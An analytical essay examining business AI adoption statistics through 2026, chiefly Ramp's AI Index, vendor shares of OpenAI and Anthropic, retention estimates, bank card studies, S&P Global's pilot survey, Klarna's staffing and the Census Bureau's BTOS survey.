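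The overall rate changed little, but Ramp reported slight declines in finance and technology and gains in retail, construction and manufacturing. OpenAI's share fell one point to 34.8%, while Anthropic gained 0.8 points and Google 0.7. Some firms may have switched from ChatGPT to a competitor, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. The totals would also be the same if some firms gave up AI and an equal number bought it for the first time.

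In that release, dated 10 December, Kharazian wrote that the rapid growth of early 2025 had coincided with a large improvement in AI models, and that the effect of the latest advances had now faded. For adoption to take off again, he wrote, either the models would have to improve again or early adopters would have to work out the best uses for AI, which other companies could then copy. He expected both but thought the second more likely, because adoption was already rising in industries that had been slow to start.

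His reason for preferring know-how is weaker than it looks, because industries with low adoption have more firms left that could buy AI. Adoption there can keep growing after it slows in technology and finance, even if nobody learns from anyone else.

The rate then rose 1.6 points in December, to 46.6%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) attributed the gain mainly to OpenAI chatbot subscriptions and API spending. OpenAI's share rose two points to a record 36.8%, and Anthropic's rose 1.6 points to 16.7%. Adoption grew broadly across industries, led by financial services, where it rose three points.

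This confirmed that the autumn pause was temporary and that 45% was not a ceiling, but not that Kharazian was right about what growth depends on. He had named two conditions without giving a date or saying how large a rise would count, so almost any later increase would fit his account. Testing it would take separate evidence that models had improved enough to win over new buyers, or that latecomers were copying what early adopters had learned. The January release included neither. The one relevant detail weighs against the explanation he favored, because finance was already among the leading adopters, at 60% in October, and had little need to learn from others that AI could be useful. The month was also a third over when he published the forecast.

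December's rise was less exceptional than Ramp made it sound. Ramp called it the largest monthly increase since April 2025, but had first estimated a two-point gain for July. Ramp had either revised the July figure down since then or overlooked it. Adoption had also been so flat in the previous three months that December's rate was only 2.1 points above August's, an average gain of about half a point a month.

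## Paid adoption in 2026: past half of firms, then slower growth

After a strong gain in December, the adoption rate rose only 0.2 points in January, to 46.8%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported a gain of 0.8 points in February, and its *What drives AI adoption?* reported a jump of 2.8 points in March, to 50.4%. March was the first time that more than half of the businesses on Ramp were paying for AI.

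| Month in 2026 | Paid adoption rate | Change, in points | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | +0.2 | 19.5% | 35.9% | February |
| February | 47.6% | +0.8 | 24.4% | about 34.4% (implied) | March |
| March | 50.4% | +2.8 | 30.6% | 35.2% | April |
| April | 50.6% | +0.2 | 34.4% | 32.3% | May |
| May | not given | — | 41.0% | 39.5% | June |
| June | not given | — | 42.4% | 39.5% | July |
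| July | 55.7%, later about 54.8% (implied) | — | 43.5% | 39.7% | August |
| August | 55.2% (revised) | +0.4 | 43.5% (revised) | 39.5% (revised) | October |
| September | 55.9% | +0.6 | 43.8% | 40.6% | October |
| October | 56.8% | +1.0 | 44.8% | 40.6% | November |

Ramp relaunched the index in June to focus more on how much firms spend, and its releases covering May and June gave vendor shares but no overall rate. The relaunch also changed how Ramp detects payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Rows from May onward are therefore hard to compare with earlier ones, especially in the vendor columns.

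In Ramp's figures as first published, adoption rose only 0.2 points in January and 0.2 points in April, less than in August, the month of the slowdown. Ramp led both releases with Anthropic's growth, so the weak overall figures were easy to miss.

### How much adoption slowed in August

The rate rose 0.40 percentage points in August and 0.62 in September, according to Ramp's October letter. A month later, Ramp revised September's gain to 0.66 points and put October's at one point. The published levels of 55.2% and 55.9% seem to be 0.7 points apart only because of rounding. In a fixed sample of 85,000 firms, these gains would mean about 340 more paying firms in August, 530 to 560 in September and 850 in October.

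The rate rose 12.1 points over the year to September, or about one point a month, and October's gain returned to that average. But few months were close to it. Monthly gains ranged from zero in November 2025 to 2.8 points in March 2026, so a gain of 0.4 points is not unusual.

Growth in the adoption rate slowed in 2026 when measured over three-month periods, but not over six-month periods. The rate rose by about 4.2 points from April to July and about two from July to October. It rose 5.8 points from October 2025 to April 2026 and 6.2 points from April to October 2026. Both comparisons span the June relaunch. If the new method alone added a point to the overall rate, adoption actually grew by about 3.2 points from April to July and 5.2 from April to October. The summer slowdown would then be milder, and growth in the second half-year slightly weaker than in the first.

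Holidays are the most obvious explanation for a weak August. In September, Ramp noted that many engineers take time off in August and that AI spending had also dipped around November and December. Ramp was explaining a fall in spending per employee, though, and the argument doesn't apply as easily to adoption. An engineer on vacation uses fewer tokens, but the employer's chatbot subscription still renews, and one renewal keeps the firm counted as an adopter. Holidays could still delay a first purchase if the person who has to approve it is away.

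The previous year's figures give little support to a seasonal explanation for the slowdown. Kharazian reported at the time that the adoption rate rose 1.2 points in August 2025. It was flat that November, which fits a holiday effect, but Ramp then recorded a gain of 1.6 points in December, when offices are emptier. If vacations had only postponed purchases in August 2026, some of those purchases should have appeared in September, but growth was still below average that month. One year of monthly comparisons can't rule out a seasonal pattern. Ramp could look further back, since its series starts in January 2023 and includes four Augusts.

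Cost-cutting is another possible explanation for the slowdown. Kharazian told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that companies were setting defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models. This lowers a firm's bill, but the firm still counts as an adopter. A move to open models, which anyone can download and run, could lower the count more, because Ramp wouldn't see firms that ran them on their own machines and paid no AI company. Ramp does see payments to the platforms that host such models, and in June, 96.4% of those platforms' customers also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp wrote in August that first-time buyers were also still choosing American AI companies.

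A change in Ramp's customer base is harder to dismiss, because the sample was growing quickly in the same months that adoption slowed. The addition of many new firms that didn't pay for AI through Ramp would also be consistent with the unexplained cut to July's figure.

August's slowdown was probably too large to be sampling noise, but it was small, brief and within the range of the previous year's ups and downs, so no special cause is needed to explain the adoption figures.

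### Who was still joining

By September, the sectors with the highest adoption contributed little to the growth. In the information sector, which includes software and media companies, the rate was flat at about 80%. Construction and retail gained the most.

| Group | September 2026 | Change from August, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% | −0.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | +0.6 |
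| Manufacturing | 60.9% | +0.6 |
| Retail | 49.9% | +1.6 |
| Construction | 43.2% | +1.9 |
| Health care | 42.5% | +0.2 |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% | +0.4 |
| Large businesses | 65.7% | +0.5 |
| Medium-sized businesses | 62.5% | +1.1 |
| Small businesses | 50.0% | +0.5 |

In September, the sectors with the most firms not yet paying for AI did not always gain the most, as health care and restaurants show. Health care had almost the same adoption rate as construction but gained only a tenth as much. A single month is a poor guide to a sector, however. Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026) found that health care and construction had each gained about seven points since the previous quarterly report, while manufacturing had gained eight and finance more than five. Ramp's *Business spend signals*, a newsletter on the same data, described growth in the technology sector as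 cooling.

Ramp has lowered its overall estimate for July since the summer report, so the July figures in that report shouldn't be compared with September's. Construction's apparent decline, from 42.0% in that report to 41.2% for August in the later data, may only reflect the revision.

Over a longer period, adoption rates in the sectors have moved closer together. In October 2025, adoption was 74% in technology, 60% in finance and 36% in retail, according to Ramp (2025). Over the next eleven months, finance and retail each gained about 14 points and technology about six, which narrowed the gap between technology and retail from 38 points to 30.

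Small firms haven't caught up with large ones. Mousicos reported adoption rates of 49% for large businesses and 37% for small ones in May 2025, a gap of 12 points. By September 2026 the gap was nearly 16. Ramp may have changed its size classes or its methods in between, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the gap shows no sign of closing.

Small businesses still affect the overall rate the most because there are so many of them. Assuming that every firm has a size class, small firms must make up between 53% and 62% of the sample for Ramp's rates for the three size groups to average 55.9%. At that share, their half-point gain accounts for roughly half of September's growth.

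#### Who funded the company

Paid adoption varies more with a company's funding than with its size. In March 2026, Ramp found that 80% of venture-backed companies paid for AI, compared with 64% of companies backed by private equity and 45% of all others. The difference held in every industry. The rate was 77% among venture-backed construction firms, close to that of the information sector, and 67% among venture-backed food companies.

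Kharazian said that venture investors choose founders who are inclined to use AI, and that they then push their companies to use it through directives and bulk deals. Both explanations are plausible, but adoption rates for a single month can't show which one matters more. A better test would follow companies through a funding round. If investors cause adoption, it should rise after they invest.

The funding figures also help address the earlier concern that Ramp's customers include too many startups. The three rates average to 50.4% only if venture-backed firms make up at most about 15% of the sample. Excluding every company with venture or private equity funding would lower the March rate to 45%. An excess of investor-backed customers can therefore have added at most five or six points to the headline figure, which is too little to explain why adoption appears common.

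In its summer report, Ramp again gave the adoption rate among venture-backed companies as 80%, though the overall rate had risen four or five points since March. If the 80% was a new measurement, nearly all of that growth came from other companies.

Ramp's map of adoption by state probably also reflects funding. Delaware had the highest rate in July, at 73.0%, followed by New York at 66.6% and California at 65.5%, while Alaska had the lowest, at 36.6%. Delaware led New York and California by six to eight points, though Ramp described the gap as nearly ten. Many startups incorporate in Delaware without working there, so if Ramp places firms by their legal address, the state's lead has little to do with its local businesses.

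#### Two outside checks

Funding can't explain why banks see so much less paid AI use among small firms than Ramp does. Chase (2026) found that the share of small businesses paying for AI on its business cards was in the mid-teens in July 2026, while Ramp's figure for small businesses that month was 49.5%. Both figures count current use, so they are more comparable than Ramp's figure and the bank's study of firms that had ever paid. In the information sector, Chase's rate was 34%, and Ramp's rate for firms of all sizes was 80.6%.

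Chase's data omit AI bought by bank transfer or on another company's card, which must explain part of the difference. But most of the firms paying for AI in Chase's data spent $50 or less in July, and firms usually put purchases of that size on a card. Ramp's statement that nearly half of small businesses pay for AI is true of small businesses on Ramp, but the share is probably far lower among small businesses in general.

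Canadian data are more reassuring about the trend. Float, a Toronto company that sells corporate cards and bill payment like Ramp, compared the same 2,644 customers in August 2024 and August 2026. The share paying for AI rose from 27% to 47%, according to BetaKit's *How Canadian finance teams are turning unpredictable AI spend* (2026). That is about 0.8 points a month, not far below Ramp's recent pace.

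Float counted the same firms at both dates, so new customers can't have produced the increase. Ramp's published method doesn't rule out that effect in Ramp's data. Float's Canadian sample leaves out firms that closed or left Float, and the firms that remained may be healthier and more willing to spend. The sample also covers only two dates, so it can't show whether adoption slowed in the summer of 2026.

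### Vendors can grow without the market growing

Much of the news about the index in 2026 concerned the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, but large shifts in their shares can leave total adoption almost unchanged. For example, if four of ten firms pay only OpenAI, one pays only Anthropic and five pay for no AI, adoption is 50%, OpenAI's share is 40% and Anthropic's is 10%. If three of OpenAI's customers start paying Anthropic as well, Anthropic's share quadruples to 40%, while OpenAI's share and total adoption stay the same. If one of those three then drops OpenAI, OpenAI's share falls to 30% and adoption remains 50%.

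Between January and April 2026, before the relaunch changed the method, Anthropic's share rose 14.9 points, from 19.5% to 34.4%, while OpenAI's fell 3.6 points and the overall adoption rate rose only 3.8. Unless an unusual number of firms gave up AI while others took it up, most of Anthropic's new customers were already paying another vendor for AI. The pattern was clearest in April, when Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9, while overall adoption rose 0.2, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026).

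In February, Ramp considered whether Anthropic was taking OpenAI's customers, sharing them or winning over firms new to AI. It concluded that sharing was the main explanation, since 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. About 16% of all businesses paid both, double the share a year earlier. The evidence was weaker than Ramp suggested, because the 79% covers all of Anthropic's customers, and the newest ones could have been different. A month later, Ramp reported that Anthropic was winning about 70% of contests with OpenAI among firms buying AI for the first time.

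Both findings can be true if first-time buyers are few compared with firms adding a second vendor. They don't show whether Anthropic enlarged the market, because a firm that chose Claude as its first AI product might otherwise have bought ChatGPT or nothing at all. The monthly figures show no consistent link between Anthropic's gains and total adoption. Total adoption jumped in March, Anthropic's best month, but rose by less than one point in both February and April, when Anthropic gained four or five points each month.

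In April, Kharazian forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within two months. Unlike his December forecast about adoption, this one had a deadline, and it came true. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April according to the figures published at the time, or in May according to the rebuilt series. OpenAI objected to the comparison. A spokesperson told Axios that the company's big corporate projects were "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card".

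Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers, so the remark wasn't quite fair. But it had some merit, since the better tracking Ramp introduced in June raised OpenAI's share more than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's growth then slowed more steadily than the market's. Its monthly gains were 2.5 points in May, 1.4 in June, 1.1 in July and about 0.3 in both August and September. OpenAI moved little until September, when it gained 1.1 points and narrowed the gap. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI was flat.

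SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, which Ramp had listed as xAI a month earlier, gained the most in October. Its share rose 2.2 points to 6.3%. The gain was more than twice the increase in total adoption, so many of its new customers must already have been paying for AI. Ramp credited SpaceXAI's coding tools and its popular agent, Grok Bot, and argued that the company could climb as Anthropic had.

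One strong month is weak evidence for that comparison. Anthropic had about 4% of businesses in January 2025 and took a year to reach 19.5%. Ramp's estimates for SpaceXAI have also been unstable. It first reported 4% for July 2026, and its later data put August at 3.5%.

Even if SpaceXAI follows Anthropic's path, total adoption may barely rise. According to Ramp, 52% of the firms that paid Anthropic or OpenAI in the summer paid both. Combined with July's vendor shares, this means about 54.7% of all businesses paid at least one of the two, while the published rate for AI of any kind was 55.7%. Only about 1% of businesses, then, paid for AI without paying either company. A third vendor can therefore add many customers without raising total adoption much, unless it sells to businesses that don't yet pay for AI.

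## Whether firms that start paying keep paying

Ramp publishes the net monthly change in the adoption rate but not how many firms started paying for AI and how many stopped. A flat month could mean that few firms did either, or that many started while a similar number stopped.

A flat adoption rate can mean that AI companies are gaining few new customers, or that they are gaining many and losing just as many. Suppose 12,300 of 30,000 firms, or 41%, pay for AI. If 100 firms start paying in a month and 100 stop, the rate stays at 41% and less than 1% of the payers have left. If 1,200 start and 1,200 stop, the rate also stays at 41%, but almost 10% of the payers have left. At that pace, fewer than a third of the original payers would still be paying a year later.

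A plateau can end even if the rate at which firms try AI doesn't change. Let *p* be the share of firms that pay, *s* the share of non-payers that start each month, and *q* the share of payers that stop. The monthly change in *p* is *s*(1 − *p*) − *qp*, which is zero when *p* = *s* / (*s* + *q*). If *s* is 1.3% and *q* is 1.8%, adoption settles at about 42%. If *q* then falls to 0.9%, perhaps because the products improve, adoption climbs toward 59%. So if adoption levels off at 41%, many of the firms that don't pay may have tried AI and stopped, rather than having no interest in it.

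### What Ramp's retention figures imply

Ramp published retention figures in October 2025, in its release on September's fall in adoption. Barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 still subscribed at the end of that year. The share rose every year after that and passed 80% in 2024. Kharazian thought firms were staying because they had more products to choose from, because the products had improved, and because investors and executives now expect every company to spend something on AI. Firms that spend to please investors, though, could stop as soon as investors lose interest.

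Measuring at the end of the year also makes retention look higher among recent subscribers, because a company that signs up in December has had almost no time to cancel. If 4% of subscribers left every month, 64% of those who joined in January would remain at the end of December, compared with 92% of those who joined in October. Late sign-ups could explain part of the rise from about 50% to over 80%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since nearly all of the 2024 subscribers would have had to join in the last few months of the year. Ramp also doesn't specify whether a firm that swaps ChatGPT for Claude counts as staying. If such firms are counted as leaving, fewer firms gave up AI altogether than the retention figures suggest.

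Retention of 80% over twelve months means that about 1.8% of paying firms stop each month. If firms had subscribed for only six months on average when Ramp checked, the monthly loss would be about 3.7%. If firms left at the same pace in May 2025 as in 2024, roughly 230 to 450 of the 12,300 then paying were stopping each month.

This rough estimate helps to explain the May plateau. In April 2025, Ramp's sample probably gained a net of close to 2,000 paying firms. For departures alone to stop that growth in May, about 2,000 firms, or 16% of all payers, would have had to leave. Some of April's buyers surely tried a chatbot for a month and dropped it, but a loss that large seems implausible. More likely, far fewer firms started paying.

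The fall in September 2025 could also have happened without a surge in cancellations. A drop of 0.7 points among some 40,000 firms is a net loss of about 280 paying firms. At the same monthly rates, between 330 and 650 firms would have stopped paying anyway, so a shortage of new buyers could explain the whole decline.

The same departure rate also lowers adoption by more points as adoption rises. When 41% of firms pay, losing 1.8% of them lowers the adoption rate by about 0.7 points, which new buyers have to offset before the rate can rise. When 55% pay, the loss is about one point. In October 2026, Ramp wrote that growth in new AI customers had slowed considerably. That may be right, but the gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points in the same letter are net of departures, so a rise in departures would also have reduced them.

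Consumers seem to be less loyal than businesses. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reported on a study of card data covering 174 million people, which found that the biggest AI providers kept fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a consumer who switches chatbots counts as a loss for the first provider even while still paying for AI.

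#### Bigger contracts

Kharazian also cited contract size as evidence of commitment. The average AI contract in Ramp's data was worth about $39,000 in 2023 and $530,000 in 2025, and Ramp projected $1 million for 2026. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) put that year's average at $1 million, as projected.

A few large contracts can pull an average like this far above what the typical customer spends. Nine contracts of $20,000 and one of $5.12 million, for example, also average $530,000. Ramp noted that the largest contracts are often with sellers of customer service agents, monitoring software and other products for big businesses, rather than with the companies that make the models. The firms signing these contracts have built AI into their operations, but each counts the same in the adoption rate as a small company with one chatbot subscription.

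Contracts can also delay a departure, since a firm that regrets a one-year deal may keep paying until it expires. They don't seem to guarantee much growth. Businesses that have seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms told Kharazian that customers have more bargaining power than the two companies, and that the contracts rarely assume unusually high spending.

### The cancellations of mid-2025

Kharazian described chatbot cancellations in the summer of 2025, but The Information did not report how many there were. Its article tried to explain a drop in adoption of half a percentage point among about 30,000 firms, which is a net loss of about 150 paying firms. Ramp later revised the drop to 0.1 points, or about 30 firms.

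The Information pointed to the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which a company could tell its workers to use, as well as the AI features bundled with Google's and Microsoft's office software. Ramp can't see where customers go when they stop paying, so a move to free tools is a guess, though a reasonable one. The free options also had limits. Microsoft, for example, still charged an extra $30 a month for the version of Copilot that works inside its Office programs.

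Many cancellations would not affect the adoption rate at all, because the firm still pays for an API or for another chatbot.

It has become more common for firms to pay for several AI products. JPMorganChase found that among small businesses that paid for AI, the share paying for only one service fell from 89% in 2019 to 72% in 2025, while the share paying for three or more rose from under 1% to 9%. By September 2026, more than half of the firms on Ramp that paid for AI were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic.

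If a firm has a 20% chance of canceling each subscription within a year and decides on each one separately, then 20% of firms with one subscription stop paying for AI, but only 4% of firms with two. Real decisions aren't that independent, since a company short of cash may cancel everything at once. Even so, the adoption rate is probably a worse measure of cancellations now than it was in 2025, and firms could cancel many subscriptions without the rate visibly falling.

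### Having paid once and paying now

The JPMorganChase study, which came out in April 2026, ignores cancellations when it measures adoption. The bank's researchers tracked small businesses' payments to more than 500 AI tools between 2019 and 2025. They call a firm a user if it pays for AI during the period in question, and an adopter if it has ever paid, even if it has since cancelled.

In a fixed group of firms, the share of adopters can flatten but cannot fall. If some firms pay for the first time in a given month, it rises, and if none do, it stays where it is. Suppose 10 of 100 firms buy a chatbot in January and all of them cancel in February. The share of users drops from 10% to zero, while the share of adopters stays at 10% forever. (JPMorganChase's sample isn't fixed, so its rate could slip if many adopters closed down or many new firms hadn't yet paid for AI. Cancellations still couldn't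 lower it.)

The share of firms that have ever paid for AI can keep rising for years while the share currently paying stays flat. In the earlier example, current payers settled at 42% of firms. If 1.3% of the firms that had never paid started paying each month, then five years later at least 73% of all firms would have paid at some point, but the share currently paying would still be 42%.

#### Did newer firms adopt thirteen times faster?

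The study's best-known result compares firms by the year they began operating. It took 77 months for 10% of the firms that began in 2019 to pay for AI, but only about six months for those that began in 2025. JPMorganChase described this as almost 13 times faster.

Most of that difference comes from counting time from a different starting point for each cohort. The last column below shows the time since the middle of each cohort's starting year.

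| Firms that began in | Already adopters at the start | Months until 10% had paid | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2% | 77 | December 2025 |
| 2020 | 1.5% to 1.7% | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 1.5% to 1.7% | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 1.5% to 1.7% | 37 | August 2025 |
| 2023 | 1.5% to 1.7% | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 4.1% | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.5% | about 6 | end of 2025 |

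Every cohort reached 10% at nearly the same time, in the second half of 2025 or just before. The 2019 firms had to wait more than three years for ChatGPT to exist, and those years count toward their 77 months. The result therefore says more about when cheap AI tools arrived than about how eager young companies are. The shares at the start are better evidence of eagerness: 6.5% of firms founded in 2025 were paying for AI from the outset, against 1.2% of those founded in 2019, though the newer firms also had much more to buy. (There is one oddity here. The study's overall rate had already passed 10% by the end of 2024, before any of these cohorts did. Either firms older than 2019 adopted more, or the cohort figures still include firms that have closed.)

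#### Better evidence that small firms stay

JPMorganChase also sorted each year's paying firms into consistent and sporadic users. A consistent user paid for AI in at least half the months the bank observed it that year, or was among the top 10% of spenders. Consistent users outnumbered sporadic ones by about 1.2 to 1 in 2022 and 2023 and by nearly 1.8 to 1 by 2025, so their share of paying firms rose from about 55% to 64%. Part of this rise was a recovery, since the ratio had been 1.5 to 1.6 before ChatGPT attracted many experimenting firms.

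The trend agrees with Ramp's, but consistency isn't quite the same as retention. A firm that pays from January to June and then quits counts as consistent, while one that starts in October and never misses a payment counts as sporadic unless it spends a lot. The study also found that the share of generative AI users making at least 12 payments a year rose from 4% to 30% by 2025. This measure has a similar problem, because a firm that starts a monthly subscription in February can make only 11 payments by December, while a firm with two subscriptions reaches 12 in six months.

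Median spending also grew, from about $50 a month to about $90 in 2025 for businesses that first paid for AI in 2019, and from $20 to $29 within a year for those that started in 2024. Some of these firms were clearly buying more. But if the calculation excludes companies that quit, the median can also rise because the lightest spenders left.

Chase's monthly card series is a better guide to current use because it can fall when firms cancel. Its July 2026 figure, in the mid-teens, does not show that nearly every firm that ever paid still does, even though it is close to the 17.7% of firms that had ever paid by December 2025. The July figure covers businesses with card spending and includes firms that first paid in 2026, while the 17.7% covers holders of deposit accounts.

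### Did companies give up on their AI pilots?

The data provider S&P Global found that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Mousicos set this finding and Klarna's return to human customer service beside Ramp's 41% as signs of disappointment. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* also paired the S&P Global finding with Klarna's return to human customer service.

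S&P's 42% figure comes from an online survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior staff, in IT and other departments, at organizations in North America and Europe. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), respondents whose organizations were already running or testing AI estimated what percentage of their proof-of-concept AI projects (small trials of an idea) never reached production. The 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of these trials. The average company scrapped 46% of them.

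So the number is based on responses that are each one employee's estimate. It also covers AI projects in general, although the press described them as generative AI pilots. Still, the increase from 17% to 42% is far larger than the survey's three-point margin of error, so it probably reflects a real change.

That change came before the May plateau and had nothing to do with it. S&P Global collected the answers between 21 October and 25 November 2024 and had published the result by 13 January 2025, the date on its *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025). Ramp's adoption rate climbed most steeply after that, in the spring.

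The same survey found that the share of organizations using generative AI rose from 41% to 60% in a year, although only 47% had expected to be using it by then. S&P Global thought this rapid adoption was itself causing projects to fail, which makes sense. Suppose a company runs two pilots one year and keeps both, then runs ten the next year and drops six. It has joined the companies that abandon most of their pilots, but it now has at least four working AI projects instead of two. If it was paying an AI company the whole time, Ramp would have counted it as an adopter throughout.

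S&P Global (2025) reported that 76% of organizations saw a positive effect on revenue growth goals, down from 81%, and that 46% of those investing in generative AI saw no strong benefit for any of their goals. Such disappointing results could eventually lead a company to cancel, but the survey didn't measure whether any had.

In the next edition of the survey, respondents classified an average of 26% of AI initiatives as terminated (S&P Global, 2026). The earlier figure of 46% covered trials that never reached production, while the 26% covered initiatives at any stage, including some that might still fail, so the two figures don't show that the failure rate fell. Among energy and utility companies, the figure was 34%, including 9% that companies had deployed and then shut down. That 9% is the survey's closest measure of firms giving up AI they were using, though even those firms may have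 had other AI projects running. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, an S&P Global podcast, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) described rising use, many projects stuck in limited deployment, and a general sense that most projects were worth having.

### Klarna's two new agents

The Klarna story comes from an interview its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave for Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025). Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year while it expanded its use of AI, and in 2024 it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In the interview, Siemiatkowski said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

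Klarna's change was much smaller than talk of a return to human staff suggests. *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reported that the pilot had two agents. Klarna hoped that recruits like them would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already employed through outside contractors. Siemiatkowski expected the company's own workforce to keep shrinking, from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. Mousicos was therefore wrong to write that Klarna had reversed its plan to use AI for most customer service. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had clarified the remarks within two weeks.

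Klarna has expanded its use of AI since then. By November 2025 its AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the workforce had fallen from about 5,500 to below 3,000, with AI taking over work from people who left. These figures don't show whether service got better, which was the original complaint. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Klarna had taken its AI strategy too far. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting list for an assistant that finds products and buys them for customers, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

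## What the Census Bureau's survey shows

Ramp and the banks can see only their own customers. The US Census Bureau surveys nearly every kind of business that has employees, so its figures can help show whether the pauses in Ramp's data were national. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has asked about AI since September 2023. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, which showed that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% that September to 5.4% in late February 2024. Many of those firms were still experimenting. Among current users, 14.5% expected not to be using AI six months later, and another 17.6% didn't know.

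### Who answers, and how precise the answers are

Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels. It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets an invitation every 12 weeks. The AI question covers the previous two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample leaves out farms, government bodies, private households and a few other groups.

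Answering the survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't. Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at about 16% in the winter of 2023–24. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau adjusts its estimates for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for enthusiasm about technology. The estimates will be too high if firms that like new technology are also more likely to answer online surveys, and too low if busy AI users ignore them.

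Unlike many of the Bureau's other surveys, this one doesn't give large businesses a higher chance of selection, so few of them end up in the results. Allen found that surveys in late 2025 drew an average of about 20,000 responses each, and that firms with 250 or more employees supplied 2.2% of them, or about 440.

The Bureau publishes a standard error with each estimate and builds 90% confidence intervals from it, by adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors. A rough version is easy to calculate. For a share *p* among *n* firms, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]. With 20,000 responses and a rate of 9%, it is 0.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 8.7% to 9.3%. With 440 responses and a rate of 14%, it is about 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 11.3% to 16.7%. (The Bureau's own standard errors also allow for the weights it gives each response, which usually makes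 them somewhat larger.)

Because single readings are this noisy, Bonney and colleagues also fitted a straight line to all 12 of their readings, and it rose clearly. In *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024), Bureau researchers fitted a line for each size of firm, using 26 readings.

### The dip of summer 2025

In September 2025, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, published a chart of the survey's results by firm size. AI use at firms with more than 250 employees had fallen from about 14% early in the summer to about 12% at the end of August. Slok concluded in Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* that the data were starting to show a slowdown among large companies. The overall rate fell from 9.3% in June to 8.4% in July, then rose to 9% in August.

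The dip got a lot of press attention. The Information reported that corporate AI adoption was slowing. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, wrote that many corporations appeared to be reassessing what AI was worth to them. The article also gave 3.7% as the rate for large firms in September 2023, but that was the rate for all firms. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, was more careful and acknowledged that the dip might be temporary, since the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months hadn't fallen.

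Kahn also noticed that use was still rising among the very smallest firms. Two weeks later, the SBA Office of Advocacy took an optimistic view of the same survey. Its *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) announced research on small firms catching up with large ones, though the gap would also narrow if large firms' use fell.

Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* warned that a biweekly survey can fluctuate but said data from 1.2 million firms should be fairly reliable. The Bureau invites that many firms to respond over a year, but the estimate for large companies is based on about 440 responses per survey.

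A post on the chart site Voronoi gave the unsmoothed figures for large firms, 15% in early June and 9% in mid-August, a period that included six surveys. If the true rate had stayed at 12%, the highest and lowest of six readings would still differ by about four points on average. Chance could therefore account for most of the six-point fall, particularly when someone has picked out the highest and lowest readings after the fact.

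Slok's chart used six-survey averages, which are steadier. Kahn dated the decline to the previous two months, or about four surveys, so the averages at the peak and the end shared two surveys. The change between them depends only on the four surveys that dropped out and the four that replaced them, which gives a standard error of about 0.75 points. A fall of 1.5 to 2 points is two to nearly three standard errors. That would normally be worth taking seriously, but Slok's chart had seven size groups, and the headlines focused on the group with the most striking fall. That group is also the noisiest because it has few firms. A modest real decline at large companies is plausible, but this survey isn't enough to establish it.

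The overall dip is harder to attribute to chance, because a fall of 0.9 points is about three standard errors if the survey was then getting 20,000 responses. But the Bureau replaced its whole sample on 14 July 2025, in the middle of the dip. The standard error accounts for random differences in which firms are sampled, but not for changes in which firms choose to reply. Firms in the old sample had already received several invitations by then, while those in the new sample were receiving their first. The June and July results may therefore differ partly because different sorts of firms answered.

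The overall dip didn't last. The rate reached 10% in September, according to Nathan Goldschlag, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now writes for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. About 14% of firms then expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Allen calculated that the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September.

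Allen also found that growth had slowed in the second quarter of 2025, both overall and in most of the five large industries in the note. This finding matters more for Ramp's May plateau than the summer headlines do, because it uses averages of four surveys, covers the same period, and suggests that growth slowed among American firms in general, not just among Ramp's customers.

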